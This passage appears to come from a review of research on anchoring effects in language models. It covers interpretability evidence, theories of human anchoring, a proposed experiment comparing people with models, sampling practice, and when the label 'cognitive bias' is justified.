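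The score also measures only part of anchoring. Its correlation with the shift in the model's average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. In Llama, instruction tuning strengthened the high anchor's effect on the score from −0.31 to −1.41, while the shift in the average answer fell from 4.2% to 2.3% of the range of options. The pathways explain how the anchor competes with the correct answer, but not necessarily why estimates move.

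### Early layers or late ones

Huang and colleagues describe anchoring as shallow because the anchor's tokens mattered only in early layers. Owusu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model both studies examined. Most of the attribution came from connections starting in the earlier layers, with a sharp drop after the middle. In Qwen, which Huang and colleagues did not patch, more of it came from middle and late layers. The studies therefore agree on Llama but disagree about whether the result extends to other models.

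The agreement on Llama is more impressive because the experiments had so little else in common.

| | Huang and colleagues | Owusu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions patched | 10 | 100 |
| Prompt | Mostly a comparison, then a free estimate | Slot-machine number, then a choice of nine letters |
| Comparison run | Random noise on selected tokens | Xs in place of the anchor |
| Measure | Change in all next-token probabilities | Correct answer against anchor |
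| Location | States of selected tokens | Connections, grouped by starting layer |

The last row may matter most. Once attention heads have moved the anchor's information to later tokens, restoring the anchor's own state makes little difference, even if the rest of the network is still using that information. An early peak at the anchor's tokens may therefore mark when the information leaves them. Connections between other tokens can still carry its effects in later layers, and Owusu and colleagues' method would count those connections.

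Noise could also have changed the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the feed-forward layers two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur with ordinary text, and they recommend replacement. The attention heads they identified also depended on which measure they used.

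Answering with a letter adds a step, because the model has to find the letter beside its chosen number. That could shift some of the attribution into later layers, but it can't explain the contrast between Qwen and Llama, because both answered with letters, so some difference between the model families must be involved. Running both methods on both models with the same prompts would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the methods.

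### Attribution to part of the prompt

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo) measures the anchor's influence from outside the network. Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparative question, the absolute question and the anchor. He compared the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100% with and without the anchor, in all eight combinations of the other three fields. The average of the eight differences is the anchor's contribution to that answer.

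The six models had between about 125 million and 7 billion parameters. When the anchor rose from 10 to 65 in a question about South American countries in the United Nations, gemma-2b's average answer rose by 28.7 percentage points, and the anchor's average contribution rose by 2.45 on the log scale, a factor of about 11.5. In gpt-neo-125M, the average answer rose with the anchor on all ten questions other than the original one about African countries, but the anchor's contribution fell on eight of them.

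The two measures can disagree because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers. Suppose a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of every high answer and subtracts 1 from that of an equal number of low answers. The model's average answer rises, but the average contribution stays at 0. The revised version of *Anchors in the Machine* therefore treats the relation between the two measures as descriptive and does not claim to have found a mechanism. Its results show that the anchor text changes the probabilities of the answers in these models, but not how the network produces that change.

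### What each theory predicts inside the network

If a network adjusts from the anchor while producing a single answer, the candidate values in its successive layers should start at the anchor and move toward the final answer. Researchers can check this by applying the network's final step, which turns a state into probabilities, to the last token's state after each layer. If the anchor for a river's length is 100 miles and the final estimate is 250, the most probable value should start near 100 and pass through values such as 150 and 200.

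*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top guesses from early layers tend to be words that are common in any text, and that later layers replace about 60% to 80% of these guesses. A change in the guess is therefore not enough to show adjustment. To test for adjustment, an experimenter could swap in a state from another run to change the guess from 200 to 400 between two layers, much as in the test that edits a reasoning trace. If the remaining layers adjust, they should bring the value down to the top of the plausible range instead of passing on 400.

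Under selective accessibility, the anchor affects which facts the model uses, and those facts affect the estimate. These models process text from left to right, so a token's state can't reflect anything later in the prompt. In the two-step prompts of Huang and colleagues, the first question usually names its subject before giving the anchor, so the anchor can't change the facts attached to that first mention. The second question names the subject again after the anchor, which makes it a better place to look for a change. Huang and colleagues found large effects there, but the model also needs those tokens to identify the subject of the question.

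An experimenter could copy the state of that second mention from a high-anchor run into a low-anchor run. If facts carry the effect, the estimate should rise, and replacing the state in the high-anchor run with one from a run without an anchor should remove most of the shift. The state might contain the number itself, so another source run should contain no number, only facts that suggest a long river, such as that it crosses a continent. If this state raises the estimate as much as the high-anchor state does, facts are at least sufficient for the effect. Path patching, which changes a value only in the input to one chosen later component, can then show whether the anchor also reaches the answer by a route that bypasses the subject.

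Scale distortion predicts that an anchor changes how a network converts the river's length into miles, but not how it represents that length. Several experiments suggest that a network's answer can differ from its representation in this way. Researchers often measure the representation with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a property from internal states. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that probes could recover the magnitude of written numbers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger, the same models were right only 50% to 70% of the time. *RepProbe* (2026) found that the final state of video models contained a much more accurate count of repeated actions than their answers did.

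Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, found a similar gap in models that estimate the slant of a surface from an image. But their "anchors" were mostly answers the models tended to give, such as 0° and 45°, and the answers in *RepProbe* also tended towards a few numbers. These cases suggest that scale distortion is possible in a network, but they are not examples of it, because those numbers did not have to appear in the prompt.

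Researchers could train a probe on the model's unanchored judgements of which of two rivers is longer, then apply it after high and low anchors. Scale distortion predicts that the probe will give the same reading after both, even though the model's estimates differ. Researchers could then copy the state that represents the length from an anchored run into an unanchored one. Scale distortion predicts that this will not change the estimate, but that copying the later states that produce the number will.

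An unchanged probe reading could still mislead, because the network may use something the probe doesn't measure. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), six models counted items, and a probe could read the count from their states. Transplanting the whole final-layer state from another prompt transferred that prompt's answer, but transplanting only the coordinate the probe had read never did. Researchers should therefore first check that moving the state along the probe's direction changes the estimate. Moving it can also change related answers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), pushing a state along the direction for a person's birth year also moved the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68.

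A model could copy the anchor without representing the river. At the end of the prompt, some attention heads would have to attend to the anchor's tokens and make the same digits more likely in the answer. With path patching, an experimenter could change the anchor from 500 to 900 in the input to those heads and leave it at 500 everywhere else. If the heads only copy digits, 900 should become more likely, but 880 and 920 should not. If all three become more likely, the heads also carry information about size.

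### Why a pathway is not yet a process

Each of these accounts needs a pathway from the anchor to the answer, so finding one can't decide between them. The pathways that Owusu and colleagues located could carry the digits of 49, a general sense of a large number, or a changed belief about how long the period lasted. To find out which, researchers could take a prompt that asks whether a period is longer or shorter than 49 days, replace "49 days" with "seven weeks" in the source run, and test the same pathways again. The pathways should lose most of their effect if they carry digits but keep it if they carry a duration.

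The types of component don't show which theory fits either. Connections between attention heads make up about 95% of the network's connections but only 68% to 80% of the top 5%, where connections between heads and feed-forward blocks are more common. Owusu and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't show what these connections do. Earlier researchers linked feed-forward blocks to factual recall, so the connections might retrieve facts, as selective accessibility requires, but feed-forward blocks also do other things.

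Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on models' internal mechanisms and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical example, researchers call a set of components "the" circuit for a behaviour after showing only that changing those components changes the behaviour. Other sets of components may be able to produce it just as well.

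*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard. Restoring a circuit should restore the behaviour, removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples. Testing a simpler replacement would be especially useful here because researchers would have to specify what the process is. If the pathways only copy the anchor's digits, a rule that adds a fixed bonus to the option containing the anchor should reproduce their effect. If that rule fails and one that raises the scores of all large options works, the pathways carry more than the anchor's digits. Owusu and colleagues tested recovery and transfer but did not try such a rule.

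The three studies used patching or attribution analysis only on models with at most about 8 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, which also limits what their results can explain. Random numbers barely move the average estimates of the newest models, so a slot-machine pathway in Qwen2.5-7B may have no working counterpart in them. This kind of research is possible on larger models, since *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* included interventions on models with up to 120 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't do the same with gpt-6.1-sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose weights are not public, but they could with gpt-oss-120b, which follows anchors closely on invented quantities.

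Forced choices give researchers a single token to measure, but the model never has to produce a number, and one of the options it reads is the anchor itself. The number of options also affects the result. The instruction-tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction after both anchors on 66% of the questions when it had nine options, but on only 2% when it had two. Researchers could instead measure how far each patch moves the model's average answer, calculated from its probabilities for a full range of written-out numbers, like the 101 percentages in *Anchors in the Machine*.

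## What would show a shared mechanism

The claim that a language model "anchors the way people do" can mean four different things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning for anchoring | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction of error | Both give higher estimates after a high anchor than after a low one | An anchoring index above 0 in both |
| Same dependence on conditions | The same changes strengthen, weaken or remove the shift in both | Experiments that vary those conditions |
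| Same steps | Both get from the anchor to the estimate through the same operations | Changes to intermediate steps that alter the estimate as predicted |
| Same physical realisation | The same kinds of physical parts carry out those steps | Recordings from brains and networks |

### Marr's levels

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analyzing any system that processes information. Researchers at the computational level ask what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, they ask which representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and at the implementation level, how physical parts carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds numbers, perhaps by adding digits from right to left and carrying, and it can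 carry out these steps with either gears or a chip.

The problem in anchoring is to estimate a quantity from what one already knows and a number that may or may not be relevant. The average that weights each source by its precision is an ideal solution to this problem, so it belongs to the computational level. Adjustment, selective accessibility and scale distortion are algorithmic theories, because each describes what a person represents and what they do with it. Lieder and colleagues combine the two levels in their version of adjustment by asking which algorithm is best for someone with limited time.

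None of the three theories specifies what neurons do, so a network could follow the same steps without resembling a brain. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) illustrates it with chess, which people can play with wooden pieces, coconuts or a computer. McGrath and Russin add that physical details can still help researchers discover the process. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could guess that the eight identical pieces in the front row all move the same way. Measurements inside a network can likewise be evidence about its steps, even though its parts differ from a brain's.

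Cognitive scientists, following Zenon Pylyshyn, call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, consider strong equivalence too demanding for comparing brains with computers and propose comparing seven broad features of a process instead, such as whether the system makes attempts and revises them. That comparison might help to identify adjustment, but it is too coarse to distinguish selective accessibility from scale distortion.

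An anchoring index of 0.40 in both people and a model supports only the claim that both err in the same direction and by a similar amount on those questions. Even weak equivalence requires matching answers across many inputs. The same index can result from a weighted average, an adjustment that stops early, occasional copying of the anchor, or a guess that agrees with the first answer.

A match across a range of conditions is better evidence, but it can also have a simple explanation. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 repeatedly judged the probability of the same events. Its answers varied most for probabilities near the middle of the range and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. However, any answers that must lie between 0 and 1 have less room to vary near the ends, so very different processes could produce this pattern.

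### From shared behaviour to shared process

The argument for a shared mechanism usually has this form, here with selective accessibility as the example:

1. Anchors shift the model's estimates as they shift people's.
2. In people, selective accessibility causes the shift.
3. Systems that behave alike in this respect probably use the same process.
4. So selective accessibility probably causes the shift in the model.

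The first premise is true only of some models, questions and anchors. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120b's answers about familiar facts, but its answers about invented quantities were very close to the anchors. People's answers often fall between those extremes. A researcher therefore has to specify the kind of anchor and how much information the model has about the quantity before claiming that its behaviour matches people's.

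The second premise depends on an unsettled debate. Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified and also reject the current version of adjustment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reported results more consistent with adjustment and noise-based accounts than with selective accessibility. A model that retrieved one-sided facts would fit selective accessibility, but it might not resemble people if that theory is wrong about them.

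Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing models with human results instead of human theories. In the metastudy, cognitive load and more extreme anchors strengthened anchoring, while debiasing and less informative anchors weakened it. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring. More precise anchors, incentives, hints about direction and a page break before the estimate made little or no difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which reports on an experiment of the same size, adds that anchors from a different dimension had less effect.

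A model can reproduce this pattern or fail to, whichever theory is correct. But some conditions are hard to transfer to a language model, because cognitive load has no obvious equivalent and a page break removes nothing from the model's input. The human pattern also isn't fully settled. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that incentives and hints about direction were associated with weaker anchoring across published studies.

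The third premise attracts the most criticism. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) objects that the premise reverses a valid inference. A network that works as people do should behave as they do, but similar behavior may also come from a different mechanism.

Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training an existing language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues point out that it often still fits people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading. The people needed the instructions to know what they were choosing between, so Centaur must sometimes be reaching the same choices in a different way.

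On the other side, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that different architectures can converge on similar representations, and points to parallels between neural networks and the human visual system. Some inferences from behaviour are also fairly strong. Ku and colleagues describe image-processing models that sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape, as people do under time pressure. If a system processes several objects at once using shared features, it should make more of these errors when the objects have more features in common. The models' errors followed this pattern.

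A match between model and human behavior is stronger evidence of a shared process when the match would be unlikely without one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model uses the human process. If it does, the chance of a shift towards the anchor is 95%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 80%. Observing the shift raises the researcher's estimate only to about 23%, because other processes would probably produce it too. A more specific result, with a 70% chance of appearing if the model uses the human process and a 10% chance if it doesn't, would raise the estimate from 20% to about 64%.

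Training text creates a difficulty for the third premise. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many estimates that people made after seeing another number. A model could learn that estimates tend to lie near recently mentioned numbers without learning why. Richardson and colleagues note that the training data mostly contain finished work and rarely the failed attempts behind it. For anchoring, that would mean text that gives a person's final estimate but not the facts they recalled or the values they rejected.

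This doesn't rule out a shared process, because reproducing the steps may be a good way to predict the result. McGrath and Russin cite evidence that language models represent grammatical structure internally and use it, although nobody programmed them to. But a model can also reproduce features of human text that have nothing to do with the task. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A bias toward common numbers could make a model's estimates look human even if it reached them by a different process.

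### Where models' biases originate

If anchoring came from one stage of a model's training, researchers would know better where to look for its cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining, which produces a base model, from those of finetuning, which turns it into an instruction-tuned one.

In one study, researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset that each model's developers had used. They finetuned both models on both datasets, three times per combination with different random seeds, producing 12 finetuned models. They scored each one on 32 biases, including anchoring, and checked whether models with similar scores shared their pretraining or their instruction data.

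The measure of grouping runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned, and concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases.

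A score of 0.104 indicates only loose groups, although it was significantly better than chance. When Itzhak and colleagues scored each scenario separately, instruction data also had a detectable effect (0.034, compared with 0.066 for pretraining). OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two models before finetuning. The conclusion is about the overall pattern of 32 biases, which anchoring alone might not follow.

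However, Owusu and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, anchoring depended on a model's training after pretraining, as well as on its confidence. Pretraining could establish the tendency, and finetuning could then change its strength.

Finding that anchoring originates in pretraining would not show whether models copy human estimates or have acquired the human process, because learning to predict text could produce either. A more direct test would train two small models on the same text, but remove from one model's copy the passages in which someone estimates a quantity soon after mentioning another number. If both models anchored equally, those passages would not be necessary for learning to anchor. The filter would miss some of them, so the researchers would also have to check whether anchoring weakened as they removed more.

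### Must a sequential processor anchor?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that models which read text from left to right cannot avoid anchoring. If so, a similar effect in people and models might follow from the order in which both receive information. Their theorem states that when an anchor a comes before a question q, the estimate ŷ always carries some information about the anchor:

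I(ŷ; a | q) ≥ I_min > 0

The quantity on the left measures how much someone who knows the question could learn about the anchor from the estimate. The proof assumes that tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, that attention weights are never negative, and that at least one weight between different positions is positive. Wu and colleagues reason that some information from the anchor therefore reaches the question and, through it, the answer.

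The last step doesn't follow from the assumptions. A positive weight somewhere in the network might not connect the anchor to the question. Even if it does, later layers can discard what the anchor contributed. For example, a network that answers "seven" to every question about the days in a week can attend to the number 12 without changing its answer.

Wu and colleagues define anchoring as movement towards the anchor, but the theorem concerns only whether estimates depend on the anchor. Estimates that always moved away from it would still carry information about it. The result also does not depend on reading in order, because a network that read the whole prompt in both directions could be influenced by the anchor too.

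Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum at 3.2 nats, a unit of information, by multiplying 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and an information content of 2 nats. They call this a rough estimate, but an ordinary anchoring experiment cannot reach it. A choice between two equally likely anchors contains only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so an answer cannot provide more information than that about which anchor was shown. Reaching 3.2 nats would require at least 25 equally likely anchors.

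A separate argument predicts that earlier text has more influence. Its proof assumes that later tokens attend equally to the two positions it compares. If they attend more to recent text, the later position can have more influence.

The experiments on models do not fill these gaps. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and list anchoring rates of 38% to 51% for six of them. Jhang's averages for newer models given random numbers are near zero, which is compatible with a tiny unavoidable influence but not with a large one.

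Wu and colleagues also tested 289 people, who saw the anchor either before or after background information. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first. They report a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But the group averages they give are 0.51 and 0.68, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, which implies a difference of about 0.79. The prediction also depends on a scaling constant that they calibrated from earlier research on anchoring. Without it, the formula gives only about 0.05.

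The effect of order may still be real, and selective accessibility could explain it, since people who have already seen the anchor may look for support for it in the background information. Wu and colleagues argue that people and models face a similar problem, which is a claim at Marr's computational level. They do not claim that the two share a mechanism.

### One experiment for people and models

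A single experiment could compare people and models on several conditions at once. Participants and models could judge whether the height of each of 60 little-known monuments is more or less than an anchor before estimating it. The anchors would be half and twice the true height, and the logarithmic index that Jhang used would measure the effect. If the median estimates after the two anchors were 38 and 66 metres, the index would be ln(66/38) ÷ ln 4, or about 0.40.

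The questions need to range from easy to hard, but a model may know a monument that most people don't. So in a pilot without anchors, each person and each model gives a range that they are 80% sure contains the monument's height. The main comparison uses questions where people's and models' ranges are similarly wide. Varying the difficulty can't identify the process alone, but it helps to find questions about which people and models have partial knowledge.

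In the baseline condition, a random-number generator supplies the anchor, and respondents estimate the height in metres after little reasoning. The experimenter then makes four changes, separately and in every combination:

- Longer reasoning: models write about 1,000 tokens instead of 50 before answering, and people think for 30 seconds instead of answering within seven.
- Another dimension: respondents compare the monument's height with the anchor but estimate its width. The experimenter chooses monuments whose heights say little about their widths.
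- Another response scale: respondents choose an object of the same height from a list without numbers. Separate, unanchored estimates of the objects' heights convert each choice into metres.
- A reliable source: the number comes from a survey with a typical error of 20%.

Each of the 16 combinations has two anchors, so every monument has 32 versions of its question. A model can answer all 1,920 versions for the 60 monuments in separate conversations. A person should see each monument only once, so 320 people answering 60 questions each would provide ten answers per version.

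The table gives the result that each account predicts for each change, compared with the baseline.

| Account | Longer reasoning | Width instead of height | Matching object instead of metres | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Weaker shift | Little or no shift | Shift remains | No change |
| Selective accessibility | No firm prediction | Much weaker shift | Shift remains | No change |
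| Scale distortion | No change | Shift remains | Little or no shift | No change |
| Copying digits | No firm prediction | Shift remains | Little or no shift | No change |
| Reasonable use of a hint | No shift to weaken | No shift | No shift | Shift appears |

Some of these entries require assumptions. Adjustment predicts a shift in the choice of object only if people start from an object about as tall as the anchor. It predicts no shift in width only if they do not also start from the anchor when estimating width. In their original forms, the three human theories predict no change with a reliable source, because none includes a step where people judge where the number came from. The last row assumes that respondents give a random number no weight.

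If respondents treat a reliable number as a hint, as the last account proposes, two results should appear together. Longer reasoning should weaken the number's effect only if it brings in more evidence, and the number should still affect which object respondents choose, because it has changed what they believe about the height.

The following results are hypothetical. They show the index on questions of medium difficulty for people and two models.

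| Condition | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Longer reasoning | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Width instead of height | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Matching object instead of metres | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Reliable source | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

All three models have the same baseline index but differ in the other rows. Model A fits the predictions of adjustment because its index falls by almost half with longer reasoning, nearly disappears for width, and changes little in the other two conditions. Model B fits both scale distortion and copying. If 38% of its answers in metres repeat the anchor exactly and the rest show almost no shift, copying explains about 0.38 of its index of 0.40, which leaves almost nothing for scale distortion to explain.

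The human results in this example fit selective accessibility when the dimension or response scale changes, but not when the source changes. People's index rises by 0.12 with a reliable source, so they may also treat the number as a hint. Model A resembles people in two conditions (width and matching object) and differs in the other two. A researcher could report that Model A's anchoring depends on some of the same conditions as people's, but not that the same process produces it.

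Mixed results like these are likely. A respondent may copy the anchor on the hardest questions and combine it with other evidence on easier ones. Averaging over difficulty could then suggest a single process that never occurs, so the experimenter should also examine each level of difficulty separately.

The results could also fit none of the three theories. If the shift comes from a reluctance to give extreme answers, as Lewis and colleagues propose, it should depend on how much room the response scale leaves beyond the anchor. The experimenter could test this by extending the list of objects without changing the anchor. If people and a model shared a pattern that no account predicted, their shifts would still depend on the same conditions, and psychologists would need a new theory to explain the pattern.

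Current models may show no shift in the baseline condition, in which case the experimenter couldn't test whether the other changes weaken it. The experimenter could still use the reliable-source conditions to measure any shift beyond what the survey's accuracy justifies.

Even if a model matched people in every condition, the experiment would not show that both take the same steps. Researchers could test the model's steps by editing its reasoning trace, exchanging the facts it lists or replacing its internal values. They can't replace a fact in someone's mind while leaving everything else unchanged, so they have to rely on response times, reported thoughts and similar signs. The evidence for shared steps will therefore remain weaker for people than for models.

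### What counts as a sample

Three hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 300 people, who differ in what they know.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a misleading result from an experiment on false consensus, in which respondents state a preference and estimate how many others share it. People usually overestimate this share. The model appeared to underestimate it by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points, but only because the "others" were repeated samples of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that models' answers also tend to be too uniform when the prompt assigns different personas, so adding 300 invented biographies would not solve the problem.

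More answers from one model give a better measurement of that model, but a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models. Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining tend to have similar biases, so ten finetuned versions of Llama provide less evidence than ten models with different origins. A single training run can also be unusual, since some biases in their study were near zero with one random seed and much larger with another.

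The questions are a sample too, since the aim is to learn about estimation in general and not just 60 monuments. If the anchoring effect varies between questions, the uncertainty in its average is approximately

standard error = √[s² ÷ J + v² ÷ (J × n)]

where J is the number of questions, n is the number of high–low comparisons per question, s is the standard deviation of the true effect between questions, and v is the standard deviation between repeated comparisons on the same question.

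Suppose the anchoring effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, and individual comparisons within a question have a standard deviation of 1. With 60 questions and 20 comparisons each, the standard error is about 0.059. Making ten times as many comparisons per question reduces it only to 0.052, but using four times as many questions reduces it to 0.030. Researchers who treat every answer as independent can therefore greatly overstate their certainty. Similarly, testing ten prompt wordings chosen beforehand would better show whether a result generalizes than collecting thousands of answers to one wording.

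Researchers can easily repeat experiments on models, so they can try many versions and report only the one that worked. Vaccaro's 2,430 combinations produced almost any conclusion about anchoring, and Vaccaro recommends publishing the plan before collecting the main data. The plan should include the exact model versions, settings and prompts, the rules for handling refusals and unusable answers, and a history of the pilot tests. Researchers who plan to test several prompts or models should list them all and report every result.

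Horton and colleagues have questioned the value of writing a plan in advance when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes plans more necessary, because unsuccessful attempts don't appear in the published paper. A dishonest researcher could still run the experiment first and write the plan afterwards.

A plan can also allow for decisions that depend on early results. In the monument experiment, the researchers could state in advance that they will replace any monument whose height a model already gives almost exactly, and specify how narrow the model's range must be to count. They should also specify which results will count for each theory. The baseline shift would not favour any of the three human theories over the others, because they all predict it. A much smaller shift for width would favour selective accessibility over scale distortion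 and copying, but not over adjustment. Favouring it over adjustment would require a result that only selective accessibility predicts, such as estimates that change when the researchers swap the facts a model has listed but keep the anchor.

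## When the label "cognitive bias" is justified

Researchers who find that a model's estimates move with an anchor often report that the model has a cognitive bias. They may mean that its answers follow a certain pattern, that the answers break a norm of good judgement, or that a human-like process produces them. To show a pattern, researchers only need to ask the same questions with a high and a low anchor and keep everything else the same. To show that the answers break a norm, they also need a standard for how far the estimates should have moved. To show a human-like process, they have to change its intermediate steps and check that the estimate changes as the theory predicts.

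A paper can easily shift from one meaning of "cognitive bias" to another. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark covering four families of bias, uses the term for patterns of behaviour and says it takes no view on the underlying processes. It then adds that the mechanisms in language models "differ fundamentally" from human ones, which is also a claim about processes and needs as much evidence as the claim that the mechanisms are the same. *Anchors in the Machine* is more consistent because it describes "cognitive-bias-like effects" and does not conclude that models reproduce the human mechanism.

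*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a critique of arguments that language models have no minds, leans the other way. It points out that people also make systematic errors, so a model's errors don't settle whether it has a mind. It also suggests that models which reproduce human biases may use functionally similar heuristics. This inference treats a pattern in the outputs as evidence of the process that produced them. The paper acknowledges the objection that its term "cognitive bias" assumes a model's processes are cognitive. A researcher who has only measured outputs can avoid that dispute by writing "anchoring effect" instead.

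### Which norm?

*Deflating Deflationism* defines a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from norms of rationality in human judgement. Applying this definition to a model requires choosing a norm, and accuracy on a single question is not an adequate one. Suppose a river is 400 miles long and a model answers 300 without an anchor. After reading that a slot machine stopped on 500, it answers 380. The estimate is closer to the truth, but the slot machine gave no reason to change it. If the model instead reads a normally reliable atlas that misprints the length as 200, and answers 240, its estimate gets worse, although trusting the atlas was reasonable.

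An openly random number should not change a model's estimate, so a researcher can detect a violation without knowing the river's true length. If the number is real evidence, moving toward it is a violation only when the estimate moves further than the evidence justifies. Moving too little can also be a fault, since a model that knew little about the river and ignored the atlas would have an anchoring index of 0 but would still be using evidence badly.

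The norm also depends on whether it accounts for the time spent thinking. If it does, as in the model of Lieder and colleagues, an estimate that would count as biased for a reasoner with unlimited time may not count as biased for a person in a hurry.

### Reasons to borrow the label

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used human biases to guess where models would fail. To adapt anchoring to programming, they placed a faulty function similar to the correct solution before the task. OpenAI's Codex, a model that writes code, often reused parts of the faulty function. When the prompt also contained at least one line of the correct solution, 32% to 61% of Codex's programs included the first line of the faulty loop, and many of these programs did not copy the whole function.

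They found a more dangerous error by starting from attribute substitution, the human tendency to answer an easier question than the one asked. They asked Codex to write programs that delete files containing all of several named software packages. When the request named three or more packages, at least 80% of the programs would have deleted files they should have kept, often because a file contained just one of the packages. This discovery was useful whether or not Codex made the error for the same reason people do.

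The same paper adapts 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions for GPT-3, with anchors 50% above or below the true value. Of the 28 answers, 12 moved towards the anchor, three moved away, four did not change and nine were gibberish. But the prompts presented the anchors as facts, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles, and moving towards a true bound could be sensible. GPT-3's new estimate equalled the anchor 67% of the time, though, which is not sensible because it contradicts the prompt.

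Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, make the wider case for running psychology experiments on models. Researchers can use the human literature to choose which conditions to vary as well as which errors to look for. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, for instance, Takenami and colleagues tested reasoning models because psychologists had linked anchoring to a lack of deliberation. They also gave the simulated buyers different personalities because some human studies had linked personality to anchoring, but they found no correlation above 0.10 in either direction. Researchers can also take remedies from the literature, such as asking for reasons against the anchor.

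However, borrowed experiments do not always give the same result. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found several human effects in GPT-3 but no anchoring, while Jones and Steinhardt found that its estimates tended to move towards anchors. The two teams used different tests, so neither result shows whether GPT-3 has an anchoring bias in general.

### What can come with the label

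The word "anchoring" suggests adjustment, the original explanation of the effect. A researcher who assumes that a model adjusts may try to reduce the effect by asking for longer reasoning. If the model is instead copying the number, it is better to delete the number from the prompt, which can't be done for a person who has already seen it.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that psychological tasks rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines, and recommends combining behavioural experiments with studies of the model's internals.

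Tests borrowed from human psychology can also miss errors that don't belong on a list of human biases. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the task that shapes a language model, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. In one task, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

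Training for reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cipher test on an early version of OpenAI's o1, which scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely.

For anchoring, this approach leads to a test that the three human theories would not suggest, which is to compare anchors of 500 and 497. The two numbers are almost the same size, but 500 is far more common in text. If a model repeats 500 much more often than 497, how common the anchor is in text matters as well as its size.

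*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) measured how often computer scientists describe their systems in human terms. It used a program that checks whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among papers on language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. These figures cover human-like phrasing in general, not the use of "cognitive bias".

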